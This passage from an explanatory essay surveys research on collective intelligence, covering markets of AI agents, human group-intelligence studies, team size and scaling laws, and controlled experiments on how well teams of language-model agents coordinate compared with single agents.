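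These successes are good evidence against using a market to train programs that all belong to one owner. They are weaker evidence about markets between owners, because whoever trains a neural network can read and adjust every weight in it, while nobody has that kind of access to the tin users in Hayek's example.

### The Hayek machine with language models

Language models have made it possible to try again with much more capable agents. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market whose agents all run the same model and differ only in their written instructions, bids and wealth. The instructions tell an agent when to bid and what to do if it wins. The system makes copies of rich agents with slightly altered instructions, and replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it is eligible, which guarantees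 it one trial.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average run reached 43.9%. The same model working alone without the restriction scored 51.9%, so someone who trained such an economy once should expect it to do worse than the single model.

The market did better on questions about company filings, averaging 52.5% against 45.0% for a single agent with access to every tool. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without offspring from successful agents, and 26.0% without corrected replacements for failed ones. The auctions helped, but selecting and rewriting instructions mattered much more.

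Each agent's bid is also permanent, whereas in the Hayek machine it depended on the state of the problem. A permanent bid cannot rise when something becomes scarce, as a price normally would, so this system resembles natural selection more than Hayek's account of prices.

The experiment suggests that copies of one model can specialise usefully. Genewein and colleagues doubted that this happens in many current agent teams. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to every tool, it briefly multiplied, then fell back to one agent. Two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist had collected broad but diluted instructions, while the specialists had precise rules for narrower jobs.

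### Economies of AI services

Drexler returned to the subject in 2019 with *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that highly capable AI could be a collection of services rather than one agent with long-term goals of its own. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep learning to do more. People would still choose the larger aims, and could have independent services check each other's work.

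This was Drexler's proposal about how AI might develop, not a system he had built and measured. Developers now sell AI as a service, and many of its tasks are bounded. But one general model often provides services that Drexler's account might have led readers to expect from many specialised systems. If the supposedly independent checkers also run on that model, they may share its errors. Agents that work on their own for a day or more also make it harder to distinguish a service from an agent with a goal.

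*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, is about markets in which AI agents trade with each other on behalf of people and companies. It classifies these markets by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned economy with close links to the human one to emerge by default. A crash in the agent economy could then cost people their savings. Stronger barriers between the two economies would contain the damage but also make it harder for agents to do useful business for people.

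They propose giving each user's agent an equal budget for bidding on scarce resources, so that rich users cannot outbid everyone else. They also propose ways to verify agents' identities and track their reputations. No one has yet tested these proposals the way Baum and Durdanovic tested their system, by breaking one rule at a time to see what failed. Equal budgets would not stop agents from colluding on prices, and some agents would still negotiate better than others.

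The equal budgets depend on the identity checks. If an owner could register a thousand agents as separate users, it would receive a thousand budgets, just as a program on a shared processor could get more turns by copying itself. Baum and Durdanovic could enforce ownership because they controlled the computer that ran every agent. Nobody has that control in an economy that spans many companies and countries, so the owners would have to agree on who issues identities and what happens to those who cheat.

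## Evidence from human groups and companies

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ tests depend on this fact. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours and finished with a game of checkers against a computer.

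Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. Psychologists summarise such patterns with factor analysis, which estimates the hidden common score that accounts for the most variation between groups. This score, called the first factor, accounted for 43% of the variation in one study and 44% in the other, compared with a typical 30–50% for individuals. Woolley and her colleagues named the factor *c*, for collective intelligence.

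The percentage makes the pattern look stronger than it is. In the first study, the average correlation between scores on any two of the five tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That average implies a first factor that explains about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the variation, and even five unrelated tasks would give 20%. With a correlation of 0.28, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its score on another. The *c* score, which combines all the tasks, is a better predictor and had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers.

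Members' own intelligence was only weakly related to *c*. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the group's average intelligence score and 0.19 with its highest. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test.

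Random assignment may partly explain why intelligence mattered so little. If people join groups of three at random, the groups' average scores vary only 58% as much as individual scores do, so the effect of ability is harder to detect. Companies that recruit selectively can differ far more in average ability.

### Is it teamwork or talent?

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a common factor of collective intelligence. The way members collaborated predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then group make-up. Collaboration was about twice as important as skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But researchers observe collaboration while a group is working,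 so these measures may partly reflect the success they are supposed to predict.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the common factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. Some of the remaining pattern could be an artefact. If a few groups make little effort, they score badly on everything, which makes the tasks look related even if the abilities behind them are not. Crede and Howardson also argued that the earlier analyses had not properly accounted for group scores coming from individuals within groups. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

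Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that some groups are generally better than others, but thought this was because the better groups have cleverer members. In a passage that *High-performing teams* quotes, they attributed around 80% of the differences between groups to members' average IQ. Their three studies were small, with 26 to 40 groups each.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce *c* succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least partly. They also found that a group's performance on a separate task had a correlation of 0.26 with *c* and 0.06 with average IQ. However, three earlier reviews, covering many more kinds of group, had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ. About 80% of the studies Rowe and colleagues reviewed were too small to detect correlations of this size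 reliably.

Supporters of *c* have since found a more complicated structure too. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found that a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Talent and teamwork probably both matter, but nobody has reliably measured how much each contributes. This modestly supports the distinction Imas and colleagues draw between competence and coordination ability. We still can't tell whether groups are worth having, because *c* only ranks groups against each other, and the highest-scoring group might still do worse than its best member would alone. The tasks also involved no outsiders for the groups to treat well or badly, except perhaps the computer they played at checkers.

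### When a group beats its best member

Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and two colleagues tested this directly in 2021. Participants assigned students to rooms, scoring points for how well each student suited the room while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex without changing its nature. In a talk abstract, Watts says that 1,200 people first did similar tasks alone and were then randomly assigned to work in groups or alone.

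Groups working on the most complex version of a task were as fast as their fastest member and more efficient than their most efficient one, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*. They had no such advantage on simple versions. The gain was mostly in speed. Groups' solutions were better than those of all but the best individuals, and MIT Sloan reports that the best individuals did as well as teams when there was no time limit. A team of AI agents might likewise be worth paying for when a problem is urgent, such as a server outage, but not when the answer can wait.

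A single task gives only limited support for a general rule. *The Task Space* describes a later experiment with 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, and 1,231 people who worked alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people working separately. This matters because the best of six people will usually do better than a typical person, even if the six never meet.

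Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of conditions, but beat the best individual in only 26%. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Complexity did not always favour groups. In Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game became more complex.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was right. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, because anyone can see whether a word is valid. They did less well at writing advertisements, which is also creative work, because they spent time discussing whether an advertisement was appealing. Groups also gained more on tasks that split into separate parts. This fits the earlier comparison between mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the successes, and the work of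 a board of directors.

Beating the best member is still a low standard if every member costs money. When asked to find ways to categorise food, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Even for a group of three, that is only about half as many ideas per person as the best individual produced.

Some of the gains from groups require no teamwork. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosinski and others that combined the IQ-test answers of people who had worked separately, by taking the most common answer to each question. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, while combinations of twelve people scored about 145. This works when people who are wrong choose different wrong answers, so it would not fix the correlated errors of identical AI copies.

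### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone with an internet connection. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day per move, and the online team played whichever move received the most votes. Four young players recommended moves, and participants shared their analysis on an online forum. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

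Chess analysis can be divided among many people because each can explore different continuations. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, collected much of this analysis, and voters usually followed her recommendations. Choosing a move is harder to divide. Voting on each move separately can produce a sequence that nobody planned, and most voters could not tell whether a strong player's suggestion was right. Late in the game, one of Krush's recommendations did not appear in time, and the voters chose a different move.

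The World lost, but it played far better than its typical member could have. It may also have played better than any of its advisers would have alone, but nobody can tell because no adviser played Kasparov separately with the same time and computer help. Kasparov also had an unusual advantage: he could read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans.

The game is therefore good evidence that 50,000 people do not make a player 50,000 times as strong. It is weaker evidence that adding people doesn't help with work that is hard to divide, because part of the work could be divided and the World gave Kasparov a hard game.

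### Diverse solvers and identical ones

*Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) gives a mathematical argument for mixed teams. In its model, each possible solution to a problem has a value, and one solution is best. A solver starts from some solution and either improves it or gets stuck. A teammate takes over from there, and the team continues until nobody can improve the solution.

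Their theorem assumes that no solver can reach the best solution from every starting point, that every solution except the best can be improved by some type of solver, and that one type is better on average than every other. If the pool of candidates is large enough, there is a team size at which people picked at random do better than the same number of top performers.

For example, suppose four solutions are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a team is equally likely to start from any of them.

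| Starting value | Expert reaches | Novice reaches | Both together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 37.5 | 27.5 | 40 |

Ten experts average 37.5, the same as one, because they all get stuck at 30. If half the candidates are novices, a random team of ten almost certainly includes both types and averages just under 40. But a random pair averages only 36.25, worse than two experts, because it may contain two novices.

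In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to the theorem. The pool contains many identical solvers of each type, so if it is large enough, the "best" team consists entirely of copies of the single best solver. The random team is large enough to include every type, including the best. The theorem therefore compares copies of one solver with a team of every type, and one of the theorem's assumptions is that a team of every type never gets stuck. Thompson concluded that the theorem does not support claims about diversity among real people. If a company hires the ten strongest applicants, they will still differ from each other, unlike the solvers on the theorem's "best" team.

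Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the best solvers were not identical. Solvers searched for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle, and each could look ahead by only three fixed distances. Ten randomly chosen solvers reached about 94.5 out of 100 on average, against 92.6 for the ten best. But because the values were random, doing well on one circle hardly helped a solver on the next, so the "best" solvers had little real expertise. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, made neighbouring values more alike and found that groups of the best solvers could then do better than randomly chosen groups.

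Thompson's objection is convincing for people, but the feature that makes the theorem unrealistic for a company's staff makes it more realistic for AI. An owner who picks the model with the highest test score and runs ten copies has built the theorem's team of ten experts. Language models usually make some random choices, so the copies will not all write the same thing, but they may still get stuck in the same place. Adding a weaker model could then help more than adding an eleventh copy. This works only if the team can recognise the weaker model's improvements, as the theorem assumes it can.

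### Large and small research teams

Laboratory groups rarely have more than six members. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied a much wider range in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether later authors treated a piece of work as a new starting point or as an addition to what came before. Their measure is:

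disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its sources, j is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and k is the number that cite only the sources. A paper with i = 60, j = 20 and k = 20 scores 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one person to 50, disruption fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, and others noticed their results quickly. Small teams drew on older ideas and waited longer for recognition, if it came at all. Most of the difference remained when the researchers followed the same people between small and large teams, so a preference among original people for small groups cannot fully explain it.

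Important papers can have low scores. A 1995 paper on the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted 70 years earlier, scored −0.58, and the experiment later earned a share of a Nobel Prize. Some work of this kind needs a large team. If large teams list more sources, their papers can also score lower without being any less original, because later authors have more opportunities to cite one of those sources.

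This might mean that someone using 300 AI agents to look for new ideas should run a hundred teams of three, but the explanation could be specific to people. A project with 50 scientists needs a large grant, and funding committees may prefer safe ideas. Agents do not apply for grants, though an owner who commits a very large computing budget to one project may become cautious for the same reason.

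### Companies and cities ten times larger

Researchers often describe the effect of size with a power law:

output = a × N^β

N is the number of people, a is a constant, and β is the exponent. If β is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of people. Ten times as many people produce 10^β times as much, so an exponent slightly above or below 1 can make a large difference to output.

Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues estimated scaling exponents for cities in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). West's book *Scale* (2017) applies the same approach to US listed companies and estimates that measures such as income scale with the number of employees with an exponent of roughly 0.9.

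| What grows | Exponent | Total with ten times as many people | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US cities | 1.27 | 18.6 times | +86% |
| Total wages, US cities | 1.12 | 13.2 times | +32% |
| Serious crime, US cities | 1.16 | 14.5 times | +45% |
| Road surface, German cities | 0.83 | 6.8 times | −32% |
| Income, US listed companies | About 0.9 | 7.9 times | −21% |

A company ten times larger therefore earns about a fifth less per employee, while residents of a larger city earn more on average and need less road per person. The decline in companies is roughly what theories of why firms stop growing would predict. Companies still scale much better than the AI agents in the early results that Imas and colleagues cite, where exponents of 0.48 to 0.68 mean that ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because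 a larger company usually takes on more work, whereas extra agents on a fixed task soon run out of separate things to do.

West's contrast between companies and cities does not show that markets work better than firms. No mayor tells everyone in a city what to do, but the residents are not working on one shared task either. Their total wages come from thousands of separate employers, many of which are hierarchies. The figures suggest that people benefit from being near many other people and businesses, but they are not evidence of what would happen if a company replaced its managers with internal prices.

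The city exponents are also less certain than they look. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Cosma Shalizi, 2011) found that output per person varies so much between American cities of similar size that population predicts it poorly, and that other curves fit as well as a power law. *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (Elsa Arcaute and colleagues, 2015) found that the exponents for England and Wales depend on how city boundaries are drawn.

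Higher output per person does not guarantee better conduct. Serious crime also grows faster than a city's population, and a company can raise its income per employee by fixing prices.

### Who survives and who joins

Most comparisons of companies cover a single point in time and include only those that still exist. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, including West, studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that about half disappear within a decade or so, often through mergers. The large companies that remain are therefore not a fair sample of those that tried to become large.

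If better-run firms are more likely to grow, large firms can look more productive even when growth lowers productivity. Suppose 100 firms each have ten employees. Fifty are well run and produce £60,000 per employee, and the rest produce £40,000. Twenty of the well-run firms then expand to 100 employees, and coordination problems cut their output to £55,000 per employee. The remaining small firms average £47,500. The large firms are now 16% more productive than the small ones, although growth made each of them 8% less productive.

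Able people also choose where to work. A large company may produce more because it attracts better engineers, who would have produced more anywhere. The same is true of cities. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon (2008), in *Spatial Wage Disparities*, followed French workers as they moved and found that differences in workers' skills explained a large part of the wage differences between places.

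Wu and colleagues could partly correct for this by following the same scientists from team to team, but scientists still choose which projects to join. Random assignment, as in the room-assignment experiment, solves the problem more thoroughly, but nobody can randomly assign 10,000 people to a company for ten years. Experiments with AI agents can avoid the problem by using copies of the same model in teams of every size.

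## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Suppose a programming job would take one AI agent ten hours. One hour is planning and final assembly, which only one agent can do, and any number of agents can share the other nine. Ten agents would finish in 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and a thousand would be 9.9 times as fast. No team can be more than ten times as fast, because planning and assembly always take an hour.

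Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for any job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided among agents, and n is the number of agents. If only half the work can be divided, even a million agents cannot quite double the speed. The formula leaves out time spent on messages and conflicts, so it gives an upper limit on the speedup.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a more optimistic calculation, based on the fact that people at Sandia National Laboratories took on bigger jobs when they had more processors. Suppose the owner of ten agents finds 90 hours of divisible work instead of nine, and planning and assembly still take an hour. The ten agents finish in ten hours, while one agent would need 91, so the speed-up is 9.1. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that programmers with coding agents will also take on more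 work, although coordination will still limit how much they can do. Gustafson's figure suits an owner who has a thousand programs to check for bugs, but it is too optimistic for someone who has only one small program to finish.

Both calculations assume that one agent could do the whole job given enough time. A separate question is whether a team can solve problems that one agent cannot, and tests of this can easily be unfair.

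### Why the budgets should be equal

A team that uses ten times as much computing as one agent may do better for that reason alone. The single agent could have used the extra computing to think for longer, check its work or try each problem several times.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of three models with repeated attempts by the best of them. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the best model averaged 48.8%. When it attempted each problem ten times and gave its most common answer, its average rose to 55.4%. A debate among all three models scored 52.7%, which was better than the best model's single attempt but worse than its ten attempts.

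Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Giving a team and a single agent the same number of tokens is a fair way to measure what teamwork adds, but it doesn't account for the value of finishing sooner. A single agent can also hold only so much text at once, so a bigger token budget does not always help it.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how the number of tokens needed to reach a given performance changes with the number of agents. Clark (2026) quotes an example in *Import AI 475* in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the team could finish in half the time.

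Ord describes the trade-off with an exponent, λ. A team of n agents does as well as one agent that has n^λ times as many tokens as each member. In the four-agent example, 4^λ × ½ = 1, so λ is 0.5, near the bottom of the 0.48 to 0.68 range that Imas and colleagues use to estimate coordination ability. If λ stays at 0.5 for larger teams, a hundred agents could do the work in a tenth of the time, using ten times the tokens. At 0.68, they would take about a twenty-third of the time and use 4.4 times the tokens.

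As long as λ is below 1, one agent working for longer on the same total budget would do better work than a team, so the owner of the team is paying extra for speed. Clark expects the returns to improve as agents learn to coordinate. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that huge numbers of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. A single exponent cannot settle the question for every kind of task, because some tasks divide much better than others.

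### Coding teams and Amdahl's law

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. It appeared as a preprint in March and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. In the preprint, all the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team did 20 small programming tasks that together produced a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data or a picture.

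The researchers varied how much the tasks depended on each other. In the most divisible version, 18 of the 20 tasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before it. In the least divisible version, 16 were interdependent. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could finish these versions at most about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one agent.

When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the teams gained most on the most divisible version and almost nothing on the least divisible, as the law predicts. On the most divisible version, the typical speed-up across team sizes was 2.2, significantly below the limit. The teams running GPT and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while those running Claude did not fall significantly short.

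Teams did much worse when the agents chose their own tasks. The median speed-up was 0.88, against 1.36 with assigned tasks, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote a teammate's finished work, or began a task before the code it needed existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 with assigned tasks. Agents also sent more messages as teams grew, as Brooks would have predicted, and sometimes spent whole rounds discussing what to do without finishing anything.

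Letting agents choose their own tasks had one advantage, because fast agents could then take over work from slow ones. Agents in teams with fixed assignments typically waited 2.6 seconds per round for the slowest member, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organised teams. The time saved was too small to make up for the conflicts.

Teams often used much more computing for little or no gain in speed. On the least divisible version, teams with assigned tasks used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

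One agent could finish all of these tasks alone, so the experiment is good evidence about speed but provides little evidence about whether teams can solve harder problems. The researchers also told the agents which tasks depended on which. Programmers on a real project often discover these dependencies only when something breaks, which probably makes the work harder to divide than it was in the experiment.

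### How teams failed in 2025

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read about 150 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems.

Roughly two-fifths of the failures came from the system's design, such as when agents repeated steps or continued when they should have stopped. About a third arose between agents. In one case, a login required a phone number as the username. One agent had this information but did not pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying the wrong username and never asked. Most of the remaining failures involved poor checking. One team wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

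Only the failures between agents are clearly caused by teamwork, because an agent working alone can also repeat itself or forget to check its work. Comparing teams with single agents would show how much teamwork itself contributes to failure.

Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues compared one agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They standardised the tools, instructions and computing. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system combines their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, members talk to each other as equals. A hybrid team combines the centralised and decentralised arrangements.

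The first version of the study covered 180 combinations of model, task and structure. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored about 81% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. One agent could study a company's revenue while another studied its costs, and the coordinator could combine their findings. On planning problems based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. In these problems, each action uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so there is little work to divide among agents.

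Across 260 combinations and six benchmarks, the researchers still found that teamwork helps less once a single agent does well alone. The first version of the paper put the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%. The smaller gains make sense because a strong agent leaves few problems for the team to solve, while the team still needs just as much coordination. The researchers also found that errors spread further in teams without central checking, and that teamwork seemed to have greater drawbacks on tasks that use many tools.

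### Teams that beat an equal budget

Pappu and colleagues let a team of three models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, practise on 15 problems. During practice, o3-mini read records of the team's earlier attempts, proposed changes to who should speak when and in what role, and tried them out. In one resulting strategy, DeepSeek contributes its unusual derivations, and the other two models then check them without DeepSeek. These derivations sometimes catch cases that the others miss, but they also contain errors.

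The researchers kept ten strategies and stopped changing them. For each new problem, the team used all ten, and o3-mini chose the solution with the best written support. A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, did the same on questions about science, general knowledge and logic.

The researchers also had the best model play every role in every strategy by itself, with approximately the same computing budget as the team.

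| Arrangement | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member, one attempt | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Best member plays every role | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of the best member | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Three different models | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| Perfect choice among members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |

In mathematics and physics, the mixed team scored 18 points higher than a single attempt, but only eight points higher than its best member when their budgets were about equal. The remaining gain is substantial, but it varied, and on one difficult contest the team and the single model tied at 39.4%. In knowledge and logic, the team's lead of 0.7 points is too small to justify running three models.

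The mixed team did better in mathematics and physics than it would have by picking the best of its members' separate answers to each problem. On one problem, all three models began with wrong answers. Then o3-mini supplied the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the conversation produced something new. The team had ten strategies for reaching an answer, and its members might have solved some of these problems separately if they had tried as often. The main comparisons do not include three different models that each work alone, making many attempts on the team's full budget. Such a test would show how much of the gain came from the conversation and how much from using different models.

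Pappu and colleagues then asked why teams gained more on some sets of problems than others. They showed ten other models one right and one wrong solution from a team, and measured how often these judges picked the right one. Across eight sets of problems, the easier it was to recognise right solutions, the more the team improved on its best member. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. In *The Task Space*, groups of people also had the biggest advantage when someone could demonstrate that an answer was right.

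The second team's results help to explain this. On 87.9% of the problems, at least one of its candidate solutions was right, but it chose a right one only 72.8% of the time. However, the correlation concerns gains over a single attempt by the best member. A single agent that makes ten attempts also needs to recognise its best one. Extra attempts by a team or a single agent may therefore be more worthwhile when right answers are easy to recognise.

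Pappu and colleagues used older models because newer ones solve nearly all the problems in some of these sets. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 very hard problems from research mathematics. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases solved 78%.

Lattimer and colleagues think that agents working together tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin and compare with groupthink in human teams. Their phased system first explores alternatives, and then a team checks each promising answer. The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, so each improvement is five problems. How much of the improvement is due to the organisation also depends on how much computing each arrangement used. Checking every promising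 answer uses tokens that independent agents could spend on more attempts.

They also divided the same ten agents in different ways. Whether one group or several separate teams did better depended on the task, and the better structure gained up to 13 points. Management researchers use the term contingency theory for the idea that the best way to organise depends on the work and its circumstances.

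People may not have to work out these structures themselves. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected managers to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he concludes that AI can learn to organise work too. The experiment by Pappu and colleagues supports this, since o3-mini devised the team's strategies, but it could practise and learn which ones had led to right answers. The agents in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues had to improvise, and most of their teams would have been faster with only one member.

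### Searching, building and pooling facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger teams with a shared goal. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had a shared forum, decided for themselves where to look, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent judged which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

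The team, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. But Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core directories, and about half of the team's flaws were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

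Much of the team's apparent advantage therefore came from being allowed to search elsewhere. Separate agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might all have gone to the same easy places. Anthropic saw team members build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and predicts that this will eventually make teams better than separate searches. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so an owner who wants to find as many as possible should probably use both. The benefit to outsiders depends on whether the owner reports the flaws or exploits them.

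A careless change to shared code can break everyone's work, whereas missing a flaw doesn't disrupt a teammate's search. Anthropic tested this risk by having teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version.

With 80 agents, teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes. This suggests that coordination ability can improve separately from competence, as in the model by Imas and colleagues, because Mythos Preview was better than Sonnet 5 in the search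 for flaws but its agents worked together less closely here.

All the games were still bad. They did not run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Anthropic told some teams which roles to fill and gave others a chief executive, but this made little difference. A team can get better at combining its work without getting better at judging whether it is good. Anthropic did not report what one agent could build with the same budget, so the experiment compares teams only with each other.

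Anthropic also tested whether teams could pool scattered facts. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job applicants. They all know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Bob. Every agent knows more in Ann's favour, but together they know four good things about Bob. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

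In 400 trials per model, groups of four agents running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If one agent can read everything, splitting the information among several makes the task harder. Teams make more sense when there is too much information for one agent or when its owners will not share it.

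Agents could avoid this mistake by giving more weight to someone who disagrees, but then a liar could mislead them more easily. In another experiment, Anthropic had one of four informants give false reports. As the informant lied more often, Mythos 5's decision accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

Adding agents can also make a group less accurate, even when each one brings new information. Thomson Reuters describes a "flag game" in which each agent receives a different piece of a flag. The researchers tried groups of 4 to 128 agents and expected accuracy to rise with group size and then level off. Instead, it peaked at around 16 agents and then fell.

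### Why copies are less useful than colleagues

Suppose eleven advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 92% of the time. Now suppose the advisers are copies of one model with a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same quarter of the questions. They answer 93% of the others correctly, so each copy is still right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 75% of the time, and adding more copies would not help.

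There is a similar limit for numerical estimates, such as how long a project will take. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, averaging n estimates is as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the shared part of the error in place of the work that cannot be divided. When r is 0.1, ten estimates are worth 5.3 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 9.9. When r is 0.5, no number of estimates is worth more than two independent ones.

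Anthropic found many examples of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game together, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, but more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Choosing the same name is harmless, but it suggests that copies of a model could easily choose the same bad design.

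Discussion may strengthen shared leanings instead of correcting them. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if their words matched. Groups sometimes developed a strong preference for one word although their members had none individually. Some settled on a word that their members disliked. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which one word became almost certain to win ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. So testing one agent, or even a small team, may not reveal what a large team will do.

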